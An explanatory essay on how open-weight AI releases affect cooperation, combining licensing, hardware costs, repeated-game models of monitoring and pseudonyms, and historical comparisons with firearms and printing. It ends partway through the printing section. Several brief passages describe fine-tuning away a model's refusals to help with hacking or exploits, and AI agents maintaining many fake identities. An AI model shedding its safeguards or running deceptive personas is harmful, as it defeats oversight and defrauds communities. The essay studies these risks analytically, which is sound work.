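# How open release of advanced AI affects cooperation within communities, organisations and states

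## What does open release mean, and what counts as cooperation?

Open release of an AI model means publishing its files so that anyone can download, run and change it. Companies, universities and public consortia have released language models this way since the early 2020s, and by late 2026 the best of them were only some months behind the strongest commercial services. A release reaches everyone at once, including the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, the firms that depend on it, the ministry that regulates those firms, and fraudsters who target them. Whether this makes it easier or harder for people to act together depends partly on what "openness" and "cooperation" mean, and people use both words loosely.

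### What a developer publishes

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a modest amount of code that uses them to turn input text into output text. The developer trains the model by running a program that adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions on an enormous body of text. The developer can then publish or withhold the weights, the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the training data and the documentation. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, add that the developer also chooses who receives each item and when. Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and two models can be open in different respects.

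AI developers differ in how much of their models they release. Users of closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, send text to the developer's service and get text back, but the weights never leave the company. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the datasets or the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). NVIDIA also releases much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). The most open projects, such as OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, publish weights, data and code so that outsiders can study or repeat the whole process.

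The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, now also defines open-source AI. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the definition requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must also provide "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, but need not release the data itself. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen well-known releases, and none provided this information. Someone who has only the weights can change how a model behaves, but cannot rebuild it or trace a bias back to the texts that produced it.

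A licence comes with the files and sets the legal terms. DeepSeek's models carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter, sell and pass on the model as long as they keep the notice. Other developers attach conditions. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, with a threshold of $20 million, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models reserved the right to restrict use remotely. Courts have tested few of these clauses, and they are hard to enforce because a developer that cannot see who is running a model will struggle to learn who is breaking its terms.

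### What open weights give that a cheap service does not

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. One is broader access, much of which a closed service can provide by being free or nearly free, but the other four are harder for it to replicate.

**Anyone can modify the model.** The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model on its own style of notes, and speakers of a language with no commercial market can improve the model's grasp of it. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A person who trains away a model's refusal to help with hacking can share the altered copy, so others don't need to repeat the work. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which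 this happened after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but within limits they set.

**Users can run an open model privately.** A group that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer. This matters most where law or confidentiality forbids sharing data, as in medicine and finance, but it also matters to a union or government preparing for a negotiation.

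**The developer does not see how people use an openly released model.** A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, investigate customers and cut them off. It loses all of these controls over any copy that somebody downloads, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. In practice, the difference is a little smaller. Bateman and colleagues describe the monitoring of closed models as immature and uneven, and doubt that anyone knows how often it delivers its theoretical advantage.

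A developer can release a closed model openly at any time but cannot recall it afterwards, because people can keep their copies and pass them on. The developer can publish a corrected version, but this helps only those who choose to install it. Irreversible release also gives security to groups that have built their work on the model, since no supplier can retire it, raise its price or refuse to serve them.

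### Who can run one

Permission to download a model is of little use without a machine that can hold it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running it. Moonshot AI recommended at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which is the same size. 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) put the price of the chips alone at about 25.6 million yuan, or roughly $3.6 million.

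The Belgian research institute imec managed with less, running Kimi K3 on one server with eight chips, which could handle sixteen coding sessions at a time. In imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the model solved 86.4% of 64 programming tasks, against 62.5% for the closed model Claude Opus 4.8. However, Kimi K3 was about eight times slower, and some of the tasks may have been in its training data. A smaller model that fitted on a single chip solved about a third of the tasks. So a university or mid-sized company can run its own near-frontier model if it has the money and a few capable engineers, while a neighbourhood association with one good computer gets a noticeably weaker one.

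Most people download that weaker tool. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads among models of known size, and models with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to the company's figures in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). However, download counts understate the reach of large models, because one company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

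A group without hardware would normally use a large open-weight model by renting from such a company. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, GLM-5.3 cost $3.60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in mid-November 2026, according to overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026). But renting has only some of the advantages of owning the hardware. The hosting company may be able to read what passes through its machines, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could arrange with hosts for some monitoring. The group can still switch hosts, since another can offer the identical model.

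Most of the leading open-weight model families in late 2026 are Chinese: Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models overtook American ones in adoption in the summer of 2025, according to Lambert and Brand (2026). 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that Qwen has the largest following among developers, who have built more than 170,000 derivative models on it. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Spark Open, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and Amazon's Ergo, which was released on 1 December. Two days later, in the comparison in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of all open-weight models and Ergo scored highest of the American ones.

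### Cooperation and what stands in its way

People cooperate when they act so that the group does better than it would if each member pursued their own immediate advantage. This is difficult because a member often gains more in the short term by not cooperating.

In a collective action problem, every member of a group gains if all of them contribute, but each gains slightly more by leaving the work to the others. For example, thousands of companies might build the same free, volunteer-maintained software library into their products. They would all gain if each lent an engineer for a few hours a month to read bug reports and check proposed changes. A company that uses the library and gives nothing back is free-riding. Inside a firm, a support team would save hours if its members wrote up each solved case in a shared handbook, but writing takes time, and the bonus goes to whoever closes the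 most cases. For a state, the standard example is tax. Nearly everyone wants flood defences, but any one household could stop paying without noticeably weakening them.

Groups deal with such problems through institutions, which are stable rules, norms or offices that shape how members treat one another. The library may have a custom that contributors who review other people's changes get their own reviewed sooner. The firm's managers can count handbook entries towards promotion. The state has a tax office with auditors and penalties, but it also relies on most people believing that others are paying.

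Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose only two companies, A and B, use the library, and each decides whether to contribute or free-ride without knowing the other's choice. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B contributes | B free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A free-rides** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

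If B contributes, A gets 3 by contributing and 5 by free-riding. If B free-rides, A gets 0 by contributing and 1 by free-riding. A does better by free-riding in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two companies that reason correctly get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than both contributing, because alternating between 5 and 0 averages only 2.5. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments he ran around 1980, in which programs played the game against each other many times. Repetition changes the calculation because a player who free-rides in one round may lose a partner in later rounds.

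An institution can also change it. If a foundation that both companies have joined fines any free-rider more than 2 points, free-riding yields less than 3 against a contributor and less than 0 against another free-rider, so contributing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The fine works only if the foundation can tell who contributed and has the authority to collect. A technology that makes contributions easier to fake, or members harder to identify, can stop the fine from working even if the rule stays the same.

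The table shows payoffs only for A and B. The same payoffs could describe two cement makers, instead of the library, who have agreed to keep prices high, with "free-ride" now meaning to quietly undercut the other. Cooperation still pays each firm 3, but it is now collusion at their customers' expense. In the story that gave the game its name, the two prisoners also cooperate at an outsider's expense, because their silence frustrates the prosecutor. A tool that makes cooperation easier helps the people cooperating, but whether it helps outsiders depends on what the group is trying to do.

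### Capable, widespread, open

The release of a strong model tends to make AI more capable, more widespread and more open at the same time, so it is easy to credit one change with the effects of another. In the case of the software library, a model capable of finding real bugs and writing correct repairs helps the maintainers even if nobody else has it. Once such models are cheap and widespread, thousands of strangers can each send in a plausible-looking repair that somebody must then read. A free closed chatbot would have the same effect. Openness lets the maintainers fine-tune a model on years of their own review decisions and run it on their own server, so that news of an unrepaired security hole never leaves the project. It also lets an attacker remove the model's refusal to write an exploit.

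We can tell these apart by imagining a closed model of the same ability at the same price and asking what would be different. Kapoor and colleagues apply this reasoning to misuse with the term "marginal risk", meaning the risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. They found that past studies of misuse had mostly failed to make this comparison. Smith and colleagues cite more recent work arguing that many of the harms people attribute to openness come mainly from capability and availability.

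The effects of openness and of low prices overlap, because openness can itself make AI cheaper. Any company may host an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price. In Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网, GLM-5.2 was listed at $4.40 per million output tokens and the closed Claude Fable 5 at $50, although GLM-5.2 did better on a test of web page design. Competition between hosts may explain some of that gap, and the size of the models or what each company chooses to charge may explain the rest. An effect of cheap AI counts as an effect of openness only to the extent that the price would have been higher if the weights had stayed private.

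## How can a tool that everyone has help or harm cooperation?

An open release reaches honest groups and the people who exploit them at the same time, so its effect on cooperation depends on which obstacles the model removes and for whom. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) names four things that people need in order to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. A capable model can strengthen or damage each of these.

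### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

People sometimes fail to cooperate only because they misread each other. Dafoe and colleagues describe two researchers choosing what to work on. One cares about a particular problem, and the other would happily work on anything as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, they may pick different problems and both lose. A model that can summarise a stranger's published work, or explain why a foreign ministry keeps raising the same objection, makes such mistakes rarer. The same model also helps anyone who wants to know what a person fears. People also don't always cooperate more when they think harder. In some experiments where people could contribute to a common pot, they gave more when they had to decide quickly, perhaps because those with time to reflect remembered that they could keep the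 money. A cheap adviser that works out everyone's best move could reduce cooperation in the same way.

Communication is easy when nobody has a reason to lie. Two hunters who can only catch a stag together need to tell each other they are coming, and machine translation lets them do this even if they speak different languages. When interests conflict, listeners rely on signals that are too hard to fake, such as a good grade in a difficult course. AI has made some of these signals easy to fake. A detailed bug report or a thoughtful application letter used to be evidence that somebody had spent an hour on it. Now anyone can produce one in seconds, so honest writers have also lost a way to show that they are serious.

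People may also lower their guard when they talk to a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI or another person. When they could send messages in every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI. About 40% cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% of those facing a human. Unconditional cooperation works well with an honest AI, but a fraudster's AI could exploit it.

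Players cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma by understanding it or talking it over, because each gains by cheating even when both know everything. They need a commitment device, which makes a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it is impossible or leaves the player worse off. An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help much, since the other player can take advantage of it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat. Whoever picks the restricted agent gets the worst payoff if the other side's agent cheats.

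A conditional promise ("I will if you will") solves the dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of American states that have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. AI could help people draft such promises and check whether others have met the conditions. People could also use it to forge the records that those checks depend on. If the promise is built into an AI agent, anyone who can modify the agent can remove the promise, so partners need a way to inspect what is running.

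Institutions supply the rules and enforcement that individuals cannot. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports an experiment in which six language models played five games with one another under different rules. A score of 0 meant that everyone cheated and 1 meant full cooperation. With no supporting rules, the models averaged 0.072. The score rose to 0.587 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, 0.695 when a mediator could act for them, and 0.801 when contracts could move payoffs between players. Showing each model its partner's record with others helped less, and two versions of this scored 0.321 and 0.227. So giving everyone a capable agent will not produce much cooperation if the agents interact without good rules.

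AI can help people design and run such rules, for example by finding points of agreement among thousands of written comments. It can also overload an office that has to read everything people send it. Institutions also need someone to hold responsible. *Cooperation After the Algorithm* (Codreanu, 2026) cites the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer relied on false output from a chatbot and faced the consequences alone. A court can punish the lawyer or perhaps the company that sold the service. If somebody downloaded and altered the model, a court may find it harder to identify a company to hold responsible.

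### How often must people notice cheating?

Suppose the two companies that share a software library each get a payoff per round of R = 3 when both contribute, P = 1 when neither does, and T = 5 for free-riding while the other contributes. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. δ is low if the company is impatient or expects the partnership to end soon.

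Free-riding is often hard to see. Suppose the other company notices it with probability q and, once it has noticed, never contributes again. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses the same set-up for sellers who have agreed to keep prices high. A company that always contributes earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A company that free-rides once earns T now. From the next round onwards it earns P for ever if the partner noticed and R for ever if not, so its total is

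T + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [qP + (1 − q)R].

Contributing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Subtracting the common terms and multiplying by 1 − δ leaves

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

The left side is the expected loss from future punishment, and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating. With δ = 0.8, the condition becomes 1.6q ≥ 0.4, so q must be at least 0.25. The totals below also cover a company that free-rides in every round until its partner notices.

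| Chance that the partner notices (q) | Always contribute | Free-ride once | Free-ride until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 15 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 15.4 | 16.1 |

Suppose each company contributes by reviewing proposed changes to the library. At q = 0.4, both do the work. Then AI makes it easy to produce reviews that look careful although nobody has read the code, and q falls to 0.2. Each company now does better by free-riding, even though the companies are no greedier and the library is worth just as much. An AI monitor that compares each review with the code could raise q above 0.25 again and restore cooperation. A large fall in q that stays above this threshold, such as from 0.9 to 0.3, would not stop either company from contributing.

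The calculation assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. AI can fake evidence of cheating as well as hide it, so this matters. If the alarm goes off with probability f when both companies have contributed, the condition becomes

δ(q − f)(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(T − R).

At f = 0.1, the required q rises from 0.25 to 0.45. False alarms make it harder to tell cheats from honest partners, and they make the partnership less valuable because it may end even if nobody cheats. One remedy is to wait for more evidence before punishing. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with statistical tests that limit the chance of ever accusing an honest player but still catch harmful cheating in a finite expected time.

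But partners who wait longer to punish, or punish more mildly, need to notice cheating more often. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) proves that when players rely on a public alarm and can't push a cheat's payoff below P, no arrangement sustains permanent full cooperation better than punishing for ever after the first alarm. So 0.25 is the lowest q that works in this example.

### Coming back under another name

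Punishment also requires people to recognise the cheat next time. In a large population, the same two people may never meet again, so others have to learn who cheated. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that if only the current partner sees what someone did, and the two will never meet again, the only stable outcome is that nobody ever cooperates. Reputation solves this by letting others know how someone behaved, but it attaches to a name, and a name can be very easy to replace online.

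Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined other groups with new stories. In another case, a girl deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies. The group then began to check whether members really had premature babies, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

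The payoffs from the library example show how this weakens punishment. Suppose a cheat can escape a bad reputation by paying a cost k in the next round for a new identity. Cheating gains 2 now, so the threat of exposure deters it only if δqk ≥ 2. If partners always notice cheating (q = 1), k must be at least 2.5. If they notice 40% of the time (q = 0.4), k must be at least 6.25, which is more than a company earns from two rounds of cooperation. If a new identity costs nothing, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating.

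A community can raise k by treating newcomers badly, including honest ones, until they have earned some trust. Friedman and Resnick proved that when people can change names freely, and a few make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble, no stable arrangement in a large population can do much better than this. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* similarly finds that people who cooperate selectively can defeat cheats who keep changing names only by rarely cooperating with strangers, which leaves everyone worse off.

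Entry fees are another option, but they exclude people who can't afford them. Friedman and Resnick preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. Cryptography would keep the pseudonym separate from the person's real name, so members could stay anonymous but couldn't start again under a new pseudonym.

False identities were already cheap before AI could hold a conversation. In the year to July 2025, the average price of the text-message check needed to open a fake account was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in Britain, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute Japan's high price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification, neither of which AI does much to change. But AI makes a false identity easier to maintain.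 An AI agent can use a hundred names and be helpful and polite under each of them for months, so a community that asks newcomers to prove themselves with time and effort is now much easier to fool. The operator of a closed model might spot this pattern and cut the customer off, but nobody can do that to someone running a downloaded copy.

### Why large groups provide too little

When there are only two companies, each can see that its own behaviour matters, but in a large group one member's behaviour may hardly matter. The economist Mancur Olson argued this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), against the view that organisations naturally pursue their members' common interests. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises it, each member's share of a common benefit shrinks as the group grows, so members have less reason to contribute. Small groups therefore organise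 more easily, and large ones have to force their members to pay, as states do with taxes.

Suppose one contribution takes two hours and saves the group 100 hours, spread evenly over its n members. A member who contributes gets back 100/n hours, and so gains time only in groups of fewer than 50. If AI cuts the work to half an hour, the limit rises to 200. Self-interested members of a group of 5,000 would still contribute nothing, although each contribution would now save the group 200 times as many hours as it took.

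Besides making it easier to contribute to a group, AI can do much of the work of organising one, such as finding members, agreeing on rules, keeping track of who has done what and chasing those who have not. Large groups stand to save the most work, because small ones, such as five cement makers, could always organise by meeting in person. But members of a large group can still ignore reminders. AI may make it affordable to run a foundation that fines free-riders, but it does not give the foundation the authority to collect the fines.

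Olson's argument is also too pessimistic for some groups. Software does not wear out when more people use it, so a company's benefit need not shrink as others join. If one company gains enough, it will pay for all the development itself. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) mentions later research showing that many communities do manage shared resources, and that a critical mass of early participants can draw in the rest.

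Whether a group reaches critical mass can depend on one person. At a party, one guest might be willing to dance alone, a second only if one person is already dancing, a third only if two are, and so on. Everyone ends up dancing, but if the second guest has gone home, the first dances alone all evening. A tool that privately tells people how many others are ready to strike or sign a petition could help them get past the gap left by a missing person. Fake participants could also fill that gap, but once people suspect them, genuine crowds become less persuasive too.

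### When people need each other less

AI can also solve a collective action problem by making the group unnecessary. If one programmer with a good model can write and maintain a shared software library alone, everybody gets the software without having to cooperate. This is a gain, but it may affect everything else the group does.

In the repeated game, P is what each side gets after the partnership breaks down. AI that makes people more self-sufficient raises P, which weakens the threat of a breakdown. If P rises from 1 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, partners must notice cheating at least half the time, instead of a quarter, for cooperation to last. At P = 2.5 they must notice it every time, and above that cooperation fails even if they do. However, AI may also make joint work more valuable. If P rises to 2 but R, the payoff from cooperating, rises to 4, partners need to notice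 cheating only one time in eight. AI's effect on cooperation therefore depends on whether it adds more to what people can do together or to what they can do alone.

Dependence affects whether people cooperate and how they divide the gains. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyses bargaining between humans and an AI that does not care about them. Competition can raise the humans' share, but only up to the fraction of the AI's output that depends on their cooperation. This limit falls to zero as the AI stops depending on them. The same reasoning applies between people. An employer who can replace a team's work with a model has less reason to keep a costly promise to the team, even if every member has the same model at home.

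Some evidence suggests that people turn to each other less when they use AI. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 office and professional workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI, and then whether they would ask a colleague for help. They were less inclined to ask after imagining work with AI, especially for brainstorming. The effect was weaker when colleagues could see the AI being used in a shared workspace. The study measured intentions, so actual behaviour may differ. Fewer questions can also mean fewer pointless interruptions. Chow and colleagues cite research in which people who often used AI at work were lonelier but gave their colleagues more help.

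*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes a slower danger. If AI handles scheduling and coordination, people may get out of practice at making requests, keeping promises and repairing things when a promise fails. This argument has no measurements behind it. If it is right, a group could work smoothly for years and notice the lost skills only when it faced a dispute its software could not settle.

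### Harm to outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues identify three ways in which better cooperation within a group can cause trouble.

The first is exclusion and collusion. Criminals use reputation systems to trade with strangers, and bidders in an auction can agree to keep the price down. A monitor that raises q for the maintainers of a library would also raise it for a price-fixing cartel.

Many of the abilities that help people cooperate also help them coerce others. Someone who understands what a partner needs also knows what to threaten. Someone who has learned to sound trustworthy can lie more convincingly, and a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable.

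Finally, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, so we can't keep cooperation and discard the other two. People sign contracts because a court can punish whoever breaks them. Even the two software companies cooperate only because each threatens to stop cooperating. Groups also learn to work together partly because they have rivals.

Despite this, Dafoe and colleagues suggest that large and widely shared improvements in people's ability to cooperate will usually make society better off. They argue first that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller. That may be true of most cooperation, but a successful cartel normally costs its customers more than it earns its members, because some customers stop buying. The customers could also use AI to organise, but there are far more of them and each has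 less at stake, and Olson expected people in that situation to do nothing.

They also argue that gains in coercive power tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and stay evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative ability add up. They accept that this argument works best when coercion only transfers wealth. For destructive power, they rely on deterrence, citing the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons.

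But deterrence requires the victim to survive and to know whom to blame. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, warn that AI could help states find and destroy hidden nuclear launchers, which would reward whoever strikes first. AI could also make it harder to tell where an attack came from, which would lower q in the repeated game. Nobody can watch millions of people with downloaded models as closely as a few nuclear governments can watch each other.

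The third argument is that larger cooperative structures seem to have outcompeted smaller and more parasitic ones in the past, as cells joined into organisms, tribes into cities and cities into states. This shows that large groups tend to win, but many states grew by conquest, and the people they conquered didn't necessarily benefit. The process was also very slow, and a society could suffer much fraud or violence before better institutions caught up.

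The hypothesis is therefore most convincing where the people affected can join the cooperation, where coercion transfers wealth instead of destroying it, and where victims can identify those who harm them. It also concerns the ability to cooperate, but releasing a general-purpose model spreads many other abilities too. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) found that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. The effect depends on people's incentives, the AI's position in the group and the surrounding institutions.

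### Equal access and equal benefit

A widely available model helps some people more than others. The cost of hardware is one reason, but even people with identical tools differ in what else they have. A firm with ten years of tidy records can give a model far more usable information than a firm whose records are in boxes, and a person gains more from a good idea if their boss will act on it.

In the study by Chow and colleagues, using AI put ordinary staff's relationships with colleagues at greater risk than managers'. This may be because managers' jobs still require regular contact with other people, while junior employees may stop asking the small daily questions through which they got to know their colleagues.

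A tool that everyone has sometimes helps the weaker side more. If a landlord with a good lawyer and 200 tenants with none all get the same AI legal adviser, the landlord saves some fees, while the tenants can understand their contracts for the first time and find out that they share a complaint. But to hold a rent strike, the tenants still have to trust each other to withhold rent, whereas the landlord can make decisions alone.

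## What did earlier technologies that spread widely do to cooperation?

Historians and economists have tried to work out what happened after guns, printing presses, radios, mobile phones and encryption software spread widely. The best-known general theory is about weapons and comes from George Orwell's *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. Orwell argued that the most urgent question about the bomb was how difficult it was to make. He thought that if only three or four countries could build one, they would dominate everyone else, but if anybody could, small states would become the equals of large ones and governments would lose much of their power over individuals.

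### Orwell's rule

Orwell proposed that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

He assumes that political power rests largely on force, and that the cost and complexity of the best weapon determine who can have it. Workshops almost anywhere could make muskets, and this helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Smugglers could later get rifles to Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans, who sometimes fought off much richer powers. Bombers need heavy industry behind them, so only industrial states can use them. So a government has more to fear from its subjects when the best weapon is a rifle than when it is a bomber.

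Orwell wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". An answer might be a fortress, a better weapon or a way of cutting off ammunition.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that Orwell did not spell out: that people with cheap weapons can organise, and that they will turn those weapons on their rulers instead of on each other. He thought an atomic bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

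### What firearms did

The history of Western Europe broadly fits the rule. Hariri and Wingender summarise the usual account in *The Perils of Modern Arms*. Soldiers needed little training to use muskets, which worked best when many men fired together, so rulers needed large armies. Rulers gave people political representation in return for the taxes and conscripts these armies required. In this account, ordinary people gained influence mainly because rulers needed them as soldiers, whereas Orwell stressed that they could use guns against their rulers. Tanks and aircraft later allowed rulers to fight with far fewer soldiers, which weakened ordinary people's bargaining position.

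To test this, Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, recorded when each independent country acquired 29 kinds of weapon, from flintlock muskets to combat helicopters, and compared dictatorships at similar levels of income. Their later paper, *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (2025), found that the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of a move to democracy the following year by 15 percentage points where the government's weapons were less advanced than average, but made no clear difference where the weapons were more advanced. *A comment on Jumping The Gun*, by Sen, Maitra and Cameron, checked the 2023 analysis and found its main results largely robust.

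According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, dictatorships with the most advanced weapons were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in any given year than those with the least advanced. A drop of that size, from 2% to 0.7% a year, would lower a country's chance of becoming democratic within fifty years from 64% to 30%.

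But these studies measure how advanced weapons are, not how much they cost. A modern assault rifle costs the American government only about two and a half times what a flintlock musket did, according to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*. A skilled soldier could fire a flintlock two or three times a minute and hope to hit something 75 metres away. With an assault rifle, a few loyal soldiers can hold off a crowd. So a cheap weapon can still help a dictator if it reduces the number of people whose loyalty he needs.

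Two other cases contradict Orwell's rule more directly, because cheap guns spread widely and brought neither democracy nor independence.

In New Zealand, Māori tribes began to acquire muskets from Europeans around the start of the nineteenth century. The guns did not guarantee victory. At Moremonui in about 1807, Ngāti Whātua warriors with only traditional weapons ambushed and defeated a Ngāpuhi force that had muskets. But from 1818, the rivalry between tribes turned into an arms race. As many as 20,000 people may have died in or because of the fighting, according to Keane's *Musket wars*, out of a population that NZHistory puts at perhaps 100,000. Many others became slaves or refugees. The tribes would have been better off if none of them had bought muskets, but a tribe without muskets was vulnerable to neighbours who had them. Governments behave similarly. In Hariri and Wingender's data,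 states adopted a new weapon three to four years sooner if a neighbour had adopted it early.

The other case is West Africa. In the early 1680s the Royal African Company, an English slave-trading firm, shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa. One historian estimates that British ships carried 150,000 to 200,000 a year by the end of the eighteenth century. In *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, Whatley (2017) used annual trade records from 1699 to 1807 to test whether the guns led to more enslavement. When Britain shipped more gunpowder than usual for the size of the trade, slave exports rose the next year. The delay suggests that people used the powder to capture slaves, since an exchange of powder for captives would have shown up in the same year. Higher slave exports then attracted more gunpowder for another two or three years. Whatley repeated the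 test with seventeen harmless goods in place of gunpowder, and the gunpowder result held up.

Guns had defensive uses too, especially behind walls, and historians still disagree about how many of the region's wars had local political causes. But if Whatley is right, communities needed guns to protect themselves from raiders, and the Europeans who sold guns wanted captives in return.

### Is an open model more like a rifle or a bomber?

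Orwell asked how difficult a weapon was to manufacture. For an open-weight model, the difficulty depends on whether someone is training, copying or running it. Training a frontier model takes an industrial effort, as building a bomber does. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, unlike making even a simple weapon such as a musket. A small model can run on a laptop, but the largest need chips worth millions of dollars.

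Whether an open model is more like a rifle or a bomber depends on how much computing a task requires. A tenant who wants to understand a lease needs only one good answer, so for that task the model resembles a rifle. Reading every message that a country's citizens send, or searching millions of programs for security holes, takes an enormous number of runs. For these tasks the model is closer to a bomber, although people can also rent the hardware by the hour. The server that imec tested handled sixteen coding sessions on eight chips. If capacity grows in proportion to hardware, a ministry with 80,000 such chips could run 160,000 sessions at once from the same free file.

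Chips also resemble ammunition, because people who have downloaded a model still need chips to run it. West African buyers who already owned muskets still needed powder, and during the Seven Years' War British slave traders said their ships could not sail until the government exempted them from a ban on private gunpowder exports. A government that controls the supply of chips has some power over people who already have a model, but restricting chips works more slowly than a gunpowder embargo because a chip lasts for years.

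People mostly use language models to write, search and learn, and rarely as weapons, so the history of communication may be a better guide than the history of guns. Orwell wrote that people had once expected radio to promote understanding between nations, but it had instead insulated nations from one another.

### Printing and the Reformation

The effects of communication technologies are hard to measure because presses, transmitters and phone masts tend to go to rich, busy and literate places, which might have changed anyway. Researchers therefore look for cases where an accident of geography or timing brought the technology to one place but not to a similar one.

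Johann Gutenberg built his printing press in Mainz around 1450, and sixty of Europe's hundred largest cities had a press by 1500. Printing, cheaper paper and better ink together cut the price of books by about 85%. The Catholic Church was an important early customer and used presses to print prayer books, indulgences and propaganda for a crusade. Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517, and within three years his publications had sold more than 300,000 copies.

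*Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012) examined whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Literacy might have encouraged both printing and Protestantism, so simply comparing cities with and without a press would be misleading. Rubin instead used each city's distance from Mainz to predict whether it had a press. This would isolate the effect of the press if distance from Mainz affected religion only through printing. He estimated that a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The paper's 2014 version gives only the figure for 1600, as a minimum.

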